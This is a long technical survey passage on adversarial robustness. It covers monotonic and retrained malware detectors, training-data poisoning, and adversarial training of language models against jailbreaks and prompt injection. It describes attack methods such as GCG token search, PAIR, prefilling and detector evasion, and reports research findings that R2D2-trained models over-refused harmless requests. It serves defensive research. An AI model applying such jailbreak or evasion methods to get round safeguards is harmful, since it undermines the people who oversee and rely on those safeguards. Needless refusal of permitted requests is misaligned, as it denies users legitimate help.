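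Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes whose values have different spreads. Suppose the "hard" class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the "easy" class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 12% of the hard class and 5% of the easy one. If an attacker can move every value by 1 towards the other class, the averages become 1 and −1, and the best cut-off rises to 0.24. Robust training moves the cut-off to this new value, which favours the class that was already easier. On clean data, the new cut-off misclassifies 19% of the hard class and only 1% of the easy one.

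Xu and colleagues tried two corrections, both guided by each class's errors on separate validation images. One gives more weight to errors in classes that do badly. The other trains those classes against larger attacks, up to twice the normal limit. Combining the two raised the lowest robust accuracy of any class from 17.3% to 30.5%, and average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3%. Average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. The classes remained far from equal, and the worst class still exceeded the limits they had set on how far its errors could rise above the average.

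Other evidence is mixed on whether correcting unfairness between classes lowers overall performance. On photographs of house numbers, the combined correction improved average clean accuracy, average robust accuracy and results for the worst class. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that reweighting classes to even out their results lowered overall accuracy or robustness. The paper attributes part of the inequality to classes with similar features, which a model easily confuses.

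These experiments compare kinds of objects, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they didn't test one. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later corrections, including methods that adjust the strength of the training attacks for each class. It also offers a way to measure the differences between classes without running attacks or retraining the model.

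## Hardening malware detectors

Malware detection is one of the few problems to which researchers have applied both monotonic constraints and adversarial retraining. A detector predicts from a file's features whether it is malicious, and malware authors modify their files until the detector classifies them as harmless. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to modify malware that had been detected by EMBER, a research detector made of boosted trees. EMBER missed 98% of the modified files in one collection and 92% in another.

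Attackers can easily add harmless content to a malicious program without affecting what it does. Removing content is much harder, because the program may break if it loses something it needs. A monotonic constraint can ensure that added content never lowers a file's maliciousness score, so attackers have to try removing content instead.

Suppose a detector flags any program that scores at least 4. It adds 3 points if the program encrypts many files and 2 if it starts at every login, and subtracts 2 each for a help menu and a licence agreement. Ransomware with the first two features scores 5. If its author adds a help menu and a licence agreement, the score falls to 1 and the detector misses it. A monotonic detector can't subtract points for these additions, so the ransomware still scores 5. However, it also flags a legitimate backup program with the same four features, which the ordinary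 detector would have cleared.

### Sorting features by what attackers can change

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector for Windows programs on this principle. Their attacker knows everything about the detector and can make any number of cheap changes, but none that is expensive or might break the malware. They started from about 200,000 features, treated each as a yes-or-no question, and sorted them by how an attacker could change the answer:

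- If neither answer is easy to change, the feature is safe to use.
- If only "no" is easy to change to "yes", the feature is safe as long as "yes" can never lower the score. Importing a library function is an example, because a program can import functions that it never uses.
- If only "yes" is easy to change to "no", they reverse the question. Anyone can strip a Microsoft signature from a file, but a malware author can't easily obtain one, so the feature becomes "not signed by Microsoft".
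- If both answers are easy to change, they drop the feature. Examples are the internet addresses that a program contacts and the descriptive data in its header.

Incer and colleagues had to recode some features to make them safe. Many malware authors use a packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, and they can easily switch from one packer to another. The researchers therefore replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for using any packer. They also turned counts into thresholds, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files. They trusted signatures only from well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs in the training data and no malicious ones. About 100,000 features remained, from 8 of the original 13 categories.

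Deciding which changes are easy for a malware author to make relies on judgement. Incer and colleagues kept imported functions because removing one is "not trivial", but they accept that a malware author could probably find another way to do the same thing. The guarantee covers only the changes they classified as easy.

### How much detection the constraint costs

The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. Incer and colleagues counted a program as malicious if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. This test is harder and more realistic than a random split, because a detector in use always scans files newer than its training data.

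On average, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector caught 74.6% with a rate of 0.9%. Both used XGBoost, and its constraint setting made the first detector monotonic. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector also had twice as many features, and the researchers didn't train an unconstrained detector on the reduced set, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from the constraint and how much from dropping features.

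Three later papers constrained detectors without changing their features: *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). Some of their results use the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and is high only if both are high.

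| Source | Detector | Measure | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues | Neural network on raw bytes | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Logistic regression on byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Boosted trees, thousands of features | AUC | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Boosted trees, 40 features | AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
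| Herzog and colleagues | Boosted trees, Android apps | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |

The constraint made every detector worse, by far more than in most of the credit experiments. Harmless programs tend to have help menus and licence agreements, so the constraint removes real evidence in malware detection, whereas a correct constraint in credit scoring mainly removes noise. The constraint could therefore explain much of the 13-point gap that Incer and colleagues found.

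The losses were mostly missed malware. Fleshman and colleagues found that the raw-bytes network's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while its precision hardly changed. They consider this acceptable for antivirus products, whose makers would usually rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs.

### Running both kinds of detector together

A defender doesn't have to choose between the two. Incer and colleagues also tested a combined detector that flags a file if either the ordinary or the monotonic detector flags it. Two detectors raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter threshold. In one test, the monotonic detector caught 55.9% of malware by itself, the ordinary one caught 69.4%, and the two together caught 72.9% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Their overlap follows from these figures:

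| Flagged by | Share of malware |
|---|---|
| Both detectors | 52.3% |
| Only the monotonic detector | 3.5% |
| Only the ordinary detector | 17.0% |
| Neither | 27.1% |

An attacker who makes only the assumed changes can escape the ordinary detector but not the monotonic one, so in the worst case detection falls from 72.9% to 55.9%. Averaged over all five dates, with a false positive rate of about 1%, similar combinations caught 75.2% of malware, and their monotonic parts caught 56.0%. The combination did as well as the ordinary detector when nobody was attacking, and was still guaranteed to catch more than half of the malware under such an attack. That guaranteed share was smaller than the 61.9% that the monotonic detector achieved alone with a looser threshold.

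Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it added monotonic logistic regression models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. The models ran alongside the ordinary ones, and another model combined all their outputs. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotonic models caught less malware overall, but reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that nothing else had caught. By then it was using three such models. This account dates from about 2019, so Defender may no longer use them.

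Incer and colleagues let a trusted company's signature lower a file's score, assuming that attackers couldn't get one. Microsoft's models ignore signatures, because some attackers had impersonated real businesses to obtain valid certificates. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, was signed with such a certificate. Incer and colleagues' list of trusted companies was much stricter than a check for a valid certificate, but the case shows that assumptions about what attackers can't do may become outdated.

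Hardening the detector may not be enough if an attacker can stop files from reaching it. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type and send it to a specialised scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, and with Google's permission they got malware through Gmail this way. A monotonic scanner for PDF files would not have stopped this attack, because it would never have received the misidentified PDFs. The researchers then developed a defence, which Google has deployed. Against the defended model, even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

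### When adding content lowers a feature

A monotonic detector is safe only if adding content to a file can't lower any of the file's feature values. This condition can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Fleshman and colleagues gave non-negative weights to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. When they added content to 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded the original network but only 0.6% evaded the constrained one, though in theory none should have.

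The cause was the way MalConv handles short files. It fills the unused space at the end with a special padding value, which should carry no information. But malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding's internal representation at zero during training, so that the network can't learn anything from it.

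Proportions cause the same problem on a larger scale. If 100 of a program's 1,000 text strings are suspicious, adding 1,000 harmless strings cuts the suspicious share from 10% to 5%, even though the program still contains all 100. EMBER's standard feature set includes many such proportions.

To measure how much this matters, Gimenez and colleagues attacked each detector with eight automatic methods, using 200 malicious files that the detector had recognised. They also chose 40 features of their own that attackers can't easily lower, such as the number of sections in a program. The last column gives the share of files that none of the eight attacks disguised.

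| Detector | Features | AUC | Files still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On the EMBER features, the constraint lowered AUC and gave no extra protection. On the hand-picked features, the unconstrained detectors already resisted almost every attack. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from choosing the features, while the constraint added a guarantee but substantially reduced detection performance. However, the attacks didn't target these detectors' specific weaknesses, and a more determined attacker might have evaded the unconstrained ones.

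### Every robust detector as a monotonic one

Gimenez and colleagues also asked whether a detector could be robust without being monotonic. Let $M$ be the set of changes an attacker can make, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if those changes can turn program $P$ into program $P'$. If $\phi$ computes a program's features, $f$ scores them and $\tau$ is the threshold for flagging, the detector is robust when

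$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

No allowed change can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "harmless" one if the allowed changes never lower a feature and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises.

They then argue the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features. For example, the only new feature can be the robust detector's verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. Because the detector is robust, an attacker can't change a 1 to a 0. A second detector that copies this feature is monotonic and gives the same verdicts.

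The result means that monotonicity doesn't rule out any robust detector in principle. If a monotonic detector performs badly, the problem is its features, since with better ones it could match any robust detector. But the argument doesn't show how to find those features, because it relies on a robust detector's verdict, which is available only to someone who already has such a detector.

Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, a method meant to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the original features, and a monotonic network turns these sums into a score. Training penalizes the model when one of the example attacks lowers any of the sums.

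Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so the first count is unsafe for a monotonic detector. ERDALT can instead use the sum of the two counts, which doesn't change. The first layer is linear, so the effects of several changes add up, and if no single change lowers a sum, no series of changes can.

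This gives a guarantee only if the examples include every change an attacker could make. Real attackers invent new ones, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT "empirically" robust. They compared it with retraining and with a simpler approach that drops any feature whose value fell in at least one example attack. All three methods used the same 1,033 adversarial examples.

| Method, all starting from EMBER features | AUC | Files still detected |
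|---|---|---|
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Boosted trees with adversarial retraining | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT with adversarial retraining | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest without the lowered features | 95.2% | 100% |

Retraining protected about as well as ERDALT and gave a higher AUC, while dropping the vulnerable features did better than ERDALT on both measures. However, all the attacks came from one software package, so the test doesn't show how well any of these methods would resist unfamiliar attacks. As with image classifiers, retraining may protect only against the attacks used in training.

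### Preserving the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity by changing how a detector combines its evidence. They represented each Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it uses. Most ordinary detectors add up the evidence from all the strings, so enough harmless strings can outweigh the malicious ones. They also use a fixed list of strings from the training data, which came from the first year, but 85% of the distinct strings in the later test data never appeared in that year.

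Their detector, MalSets, uses multiple-instance learning, which treats each app as a bag of separate items and looks for any item that gives it away. A general-purpose language model first turns each string into a list of numbers, so the detector can also handle strings it has never seen. A small network converts these numbers into values on 200 channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value from any string in the app. If $S$ is the app's original set of strings, $o$ is what the attacker adds, and $r$ gives the highest value on each channel, then

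$$r(S \cup o) = \max\big(r(S),\, r(o)\big) \ge r(S).$$

Added strings can therefore raise a channel but never lower it. A final layer with non-negative weights turns the channels into a score, so added strings can't lower the score either.

Both parts are necessary. Suppose there are only two channels and a malicious app has the values (0.9, 0.3). An attacker adds a harmless string with the values (0.1, 0.6), which changes the app's values to (0.9, 0.6). If the final layer's weights are 2 and −3, the score falls from 0.9 to 0. If they are 2 and 0.5, it rises from 1.95 to 2.1. In the experiments, the strongest attack disguised 96.5% of the malware that a version with an unconstrained final layer had detected.

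The dataset contained 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. None of the five attacks, including one with full knowledge of the detector, disguised any app that MalSets had detected. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the version with the unconstrained final layer, a relative drop of 20%. The same constraint caused relative drops of 37% for boosted trees and 65% for an older type of neural network. MalSets also did slightly better than the unconstrained versions of those two detectors.

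Handling unfamiliar strings explains part of this. A monotonic detector can't separate a malicious app from a harmless one that contains all its features and more, because the harmless app must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector knew only 10,000 strings, and 3% when it used every string.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. The study also used a single dataset and simulated the attacks by calculating how each addition would change an app's features. An F1 score of 38.4% is low, but these apps were difficult for all the detectors, and the best of the twelve earlier ones reached only 43.6%.

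### False alarms after retraining

Retraining doesn't require anyone to sort features or decide their directions, but it can make a detector flag far too many harmless files. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites one earlier attempt that raised a PDF detector's false positive rate to as much as 85% and another that raised an Android detector's to 67%. A mail service that receives a million harmless PDFs a day would wrongly flag 850,000 of them at 85%, compared with 700 at the 0.07% rate of Chen and colleagues' ordinary network.

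This happens because attackers imitate harmless files. A disguised malicious file can end up with almost the same features as a harmless one, so training the detector to flag the malicious file leads it to flag the harmless one as well. For images, a limit on the size of changes reduces this problem, but malware authors don't have to keep to such a limit.

Chen and colleagues therefore limited changes by the number of main branches they affect in a PDF file's tree structure, regardless of how much content they add or delete within those branches. The main branches hold things like pages and document information, and there were up to 42 kinds in their data. Retraining a network on files with one or two changed branches, or with 41 added ones, kept its false positive rate at 0.15% or below.

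### The two methods on the same PDFs

The same study compared retraining with monotonic boosted trees and with networks that used certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss. For each malicious test file, Chen and colleagues then tried to prove that no change of a given kind could make the detector classify it as harmless. The last three columns show the share of files for which they succeeded.

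| Detector | False positive rate | Adding to one branch | Adding anywhere | Deleting from one branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Adversarially retrained network | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% |
| Certified for changes to one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Certified for these and for adding anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |

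Monotonic trees gave the best protection against added content, as their design guarantees, but almost none against deletions. Their false positive rate was about 25 times that of the ordinary network. The certified network in the last row had a similarly high rate, which suggests that any method that resists unlimited additions will produce more false alarms.

The retrained network had no proven protection against additions, but it resisted one gradient attack better than the ordinary network did. The attack, which could add content to only one branch, failed on 84.6% of the malicious files against the retrained network but succeeded on all of them against the ordinary one. A stronger attack might have succeeded on more files.

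Chen and colleagues then removed the limits. They used an automated search that could add, delete or replace any part of a PDF, and ran each result to check that it was still malicious. The search eventually disguised every file from the ordinary, retrained and first certified networks. Retraining made the attack harder and certified training made it harder still, since the search had to change at most 133 features for the ordinary network, 252 for the retrained one and 475 for the certified one.

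This search worked poorly against the monotonic trees because it often deleted the malicious code itself. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack that avoided this mistake, and it disguised every file from the trees by changing at most 10 features. A similar attack on the first certified network had to change at least 263 features. The second certified network, trained for several properties at once, still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attacks.

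Monotonicity therefore protected these detectors only as long as attackers couldn't remove features without breaking the malware, and removing them turned out to be easier than expected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the monotonic detectors were trees and the others were neural networks. The data were also unusually easy to classify, since the ordinary network got 99.95% of test files right. The large gap between monotonic and ordinary detectors in Incer and colleagues' tests suggests that all these methods would reduce accuracy more on harder data.

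A final test used 250 harmless PDFs with malicious code hidden inside them. The monotonic trees caught 48.8% of these files and the second certified network caught 50.8%, a difference of five files. The ordinary, retrained and first certified networks caught none. A detector that can't count a file's harmless content as evidence of innocence has a better chance of detecting malicious code added to it.

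### Retraining month by month

Companies regularly retrain their detectors as new malware appears. Herzog and colleagues simulated this for Android apps over 30 months. Each month, every detector selected the 400 apps it was least sure about, an analyst labelled them correctly, and the detector trained on them. In one version of the test, attackers with full knowledge of the current detector disguised every malicious app, and the detector could select the disguised apps for labelling. The table gives F1 scores, except in the last column.

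| Detector | No attack | Attacked, no retraining on disguised apps | Attacked, with such retraining | Malware disguised despite retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 24.5% |
| Best earlier detector (DRMD) | 43.6% | 0% | 32.3% | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 0% | 7.5% | 79.6% |

Retraining worked well for some detectors and barely at all for others. It restored most of the performance that the unconstrained version of MalSets had lost to attacks, leaving that version only 1.7 points behind the monotonic one. Without attacks, the unconstrained version was 9.7 points ahead. A defender who expects only some malware authors to attack the detector could therefore reasonably prefer retraining, if analysts see the disguised apps soon enough.

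Attackers can make a detector less likely to select an app for labelling by changing the app until the detector is confident enough in its wrong answer. In a harsher version of the test, where attackers did this to each app, the unconstrained detector's F1 score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

### Retraining on mislabelled files

The analysts in that simulation never made mistakes. Antivirus companies receive too many files for people to check, so they often rely on other detectors for labels. If a disguised file also evades one of those detectors, it enters the training data as harmless, and retraining teaches the new detector to let similar files through.

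Košťál and Jureček measured how much mislabelled training data can damage a malware detector. They trained boosted trees on ordinary malware and harmless files, then replaced a small part of the training data with disguised malware and varied how much of it was mislabelled. The original detector missed 26.1% of disguised files. A detector trained on data containing 0.5% mislabelled disguised malware missed 92.8%. Both had an F1 score of 99.60% on ordinary malware and harmless files, so a company that tested only on those wouldn't have noticed the problem.

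The same kind of retraining helped when the labels were correct. It generally improved detection of disguised files when at most 10% of the added files were mislabeled, but made detection worse at every amount tested when 20% or more were. In a second, more varied collection, the original detector missed 72.9% of disguised files, and retraining still helped when 20% of the labels were wrong.

The increase from 26.1% to 92.8% may overstate the danger for other detectors. The first collection contained many similar files from only 17 malware families, and Košťál and Jureček believe the detector overfitted to them. When they tested it on the second collection, it found only 27.5% of the malware. Some of the disguised files were also faulty, though the researchers expect this had little effect.

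A monotonic constraint doesn't correct for bad training data, because the data still determine how much each feature counts. If enough malware is labeled "harmless", training can reduce the weight of a malicious feature to zero without violating the constraint. Incer and colleagues excluded corrupted training data from their threat model. Herzog and colleagues warn that attackers could also corrupt the data by adding malicious features to harmless apps.

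## Retraining language models against attacks

Someone attacking a chatbot can type almost anything, whereas a malware author has to keep the malware working. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker looks for wording that gets an answer anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Developers counter both with the same loop of searching for attacks and retraining that they use for images and malware.

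### What changes when the input is text

Limiting an attack to small changes works for photographs but not for text, because the size of a change to text doesn't indicate whether its meaning has changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while an attacker can bury a harmful request in pages of fiction without changing its meaning. Developers therefore can't easily define the set of allowed changes in the min-max objective. They often settle for a narrow set, such as adding a fixed number of words to the end of a request, and hope that the protection also works against other attacks.

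Even a narrow set is slow to search. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings. An image attack can move each pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a token can only be swapped for another token. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard automated attack, therefore uses gradients only to suggest replacement tokens, then tries many of them on the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding one 20-token ending takes 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 runs of the model. By comparison, the standard attack in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, takes seven steps.

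It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a chatbot has worked. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the length of the replies alone could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

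### An early test with human attackers

The simplest method is to pay people to find failures and then train the model on those failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier blocked the fourth if it introduced a physical injury to any character. The researchers wanted the classifier to almost never let an injury through. They used injuries as a stand-in for the catastrophic failures of future systems because people can recognise injuries without special training.

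The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three rounds of attacks followed, and people labelled all the results:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe. This round added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

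Ziegler and colleagues kept ordinary classification as the training objective and replaced some of the original examples with the new ones. To measure progress, they timed how long contractors took on average to find a failure.

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, but contractors still found one in less than an hour. The remaining failures were somewhat milder. The worst of ten sampled examples that fooled the first classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst of ten that fooled the last only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers attacked the last classifier themselves, they found descriptions of direct injury that it missed, partly because they searched differently from the contractors.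 Retraining had apparently protected the classifier better against the contractors' usual attacks than against descriptions of injury in general. The earlier classifiers shared most of these weaknesses, since examples that fooled the last one fooled them nearly as often.

A test on ordinary stories would not have shown the improvement. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of those excerpts.

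Both classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts, because Ziegler and colleagues had set a very strict threshold. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could keep generating sentences until one passed, but a chatbot user whose harmless request is refused cannot get an answer this way.

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues replaced the human attackers with GCG. Earlier researchers had trained a model on a fixed set of attack prompts, with poor results. Finding new prompts for every training step would have been far too slow, since a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), saves time by reusing old attacks:

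1. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful reply it is meant to produce.
2. At each training step, it takes eight prompts from the pool and improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
3. It updates the model to resist the improved prompts.
4. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful reply $t$ and a fixed refusal $r$, the loss is

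$$L = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + L_{\text{help}}.$$

The first term shrinks as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and the second as the refusal becomes more likely. The last term is the ordinary training loss on helpful conversations. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request.

Training with R2D2 took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the retrained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Image classifiers have the same weakness when developers train them on only one kind of attack.

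The model also seemed to have lost little of its usefulness on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where it scored 6.0 out of 10 and a comparable model scored 6.5. But *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that it answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands. Asking politely also got it to answer some harmful requests.

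Standard tests had missed the problem because some use questions worded differently from the training data, while others leave out the formatting that marks a conversation. The model refused much less without that formatting.

### Attacking embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Unlike tokens, embeddings can be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker with access to the model can use projected gradient descent (PGD) on them, as on the pixels of an image. The changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether a model that resists these inputs would also resist attacks made of words.

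In their first method, CAT, each training example has a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The attack takes ten steps to find the small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big] + L_{\text{help}},$$

apart from weights and cut-offs that stop any one term from dominating. Their second method, CAPO, needs no helpful conversations. It compares the model with its original version and rewards it for preferring the safe reply by a set margin, which discourages it from drifting towards refusing everything.

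CAT and CAPO both take far less computation than R2D2. One R2D2 attack requires 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 for an embedding attack. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's training run took 299 times as many passes as CAPO's, and their figures imply a ratio of 708 for CAT. But they assumed that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues reported. With 500 steps, the ratios would be about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT.

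The table shows results for three small models. AutoDAN evolves readable attack prompts, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. The last three columns give attack success rates on 40 harmful requests.

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench score | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 100% | 7.3 | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
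| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 5.7 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 99% | 5.5 | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 100% | 6.7 | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 100% | 5.8 | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 97.5% | 8.1 | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 7.4 | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90% | 7.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protection against changed embeddings carried over to attacks that use words, but unevenly. CAT almost stopped PAIR on Zephyr, but it made little difference on Mistral and none on Phi-3-Mini. It also made Phi-3-Mini refuse about a third of harmless requests. CAPO did better on Phi-3-Mini, although a fourth attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded 17.5% of the time. Every retrained model scored lower on conversation than it had before retraining.

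The protection came from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini and Gemma, a small Google model, with CAPO's loss but without changing the embeddings, GCG succeeded about as often as before. Continuous adversarial training remains in use because it is fast. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, a 2026 paper, explains that PGD can usually find the embedding changes quickly, while searching for strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation.

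### Attacking the model's internal activations

A language model passes its embeddings through many layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed these activations as well in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so the researchers expected attacks there to reach more of the circuitry behind harmful replies.

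Let $f$ be the layers before the attack and $g$ the layers after it. The attack chooses a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful reply $\tilde y$ as likely as possible, and training then teaches the model to give the safe reply $y$ in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

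The researchers attacked four of the model's layers at once, along with its embeddings. They also trained the model on harmless conversations, or penalised it for answering them differently from the original model. On Llama 3 8B, they compared the combined method with refusal training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without attacking it.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
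|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker starts the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Training against the internal attacks lowered the success rate of every kind of attack that still worked after refusal training, including PAIR, which refusal training had made more successful. It caused almost no extra refusals but lowered general knowledge scores by 2.6 points. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automated judge counted as harmful were not. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

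In the same study, the original Llama 2 answered 97.6% of harmless requests, the version trained with internal attacks answered 96.2%, and an R2D2 version answered 93.8%. Xhonneux and colleagues measured a far lower rate, 42.5%, for an R2D2 version of Zephyr. The starting models and the requests both differed, so neither R2D2 figure shows how often the method causes refusals in general.

The combined method took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. That is a saving of more than 700 times over R2D2, but Sheshadri and colleagues used only about 36 times fewer chip-hours. The count of passes doesn't reflect that chips can process many passes in parallel.

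### Whether larger models are easier to protect

These models were all small by current standards. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how robustness changes with size, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They worked mainly on classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because success is easy to define and even the smallest models can do them.

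Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues also found no link between size and robustness within families of chatbots.

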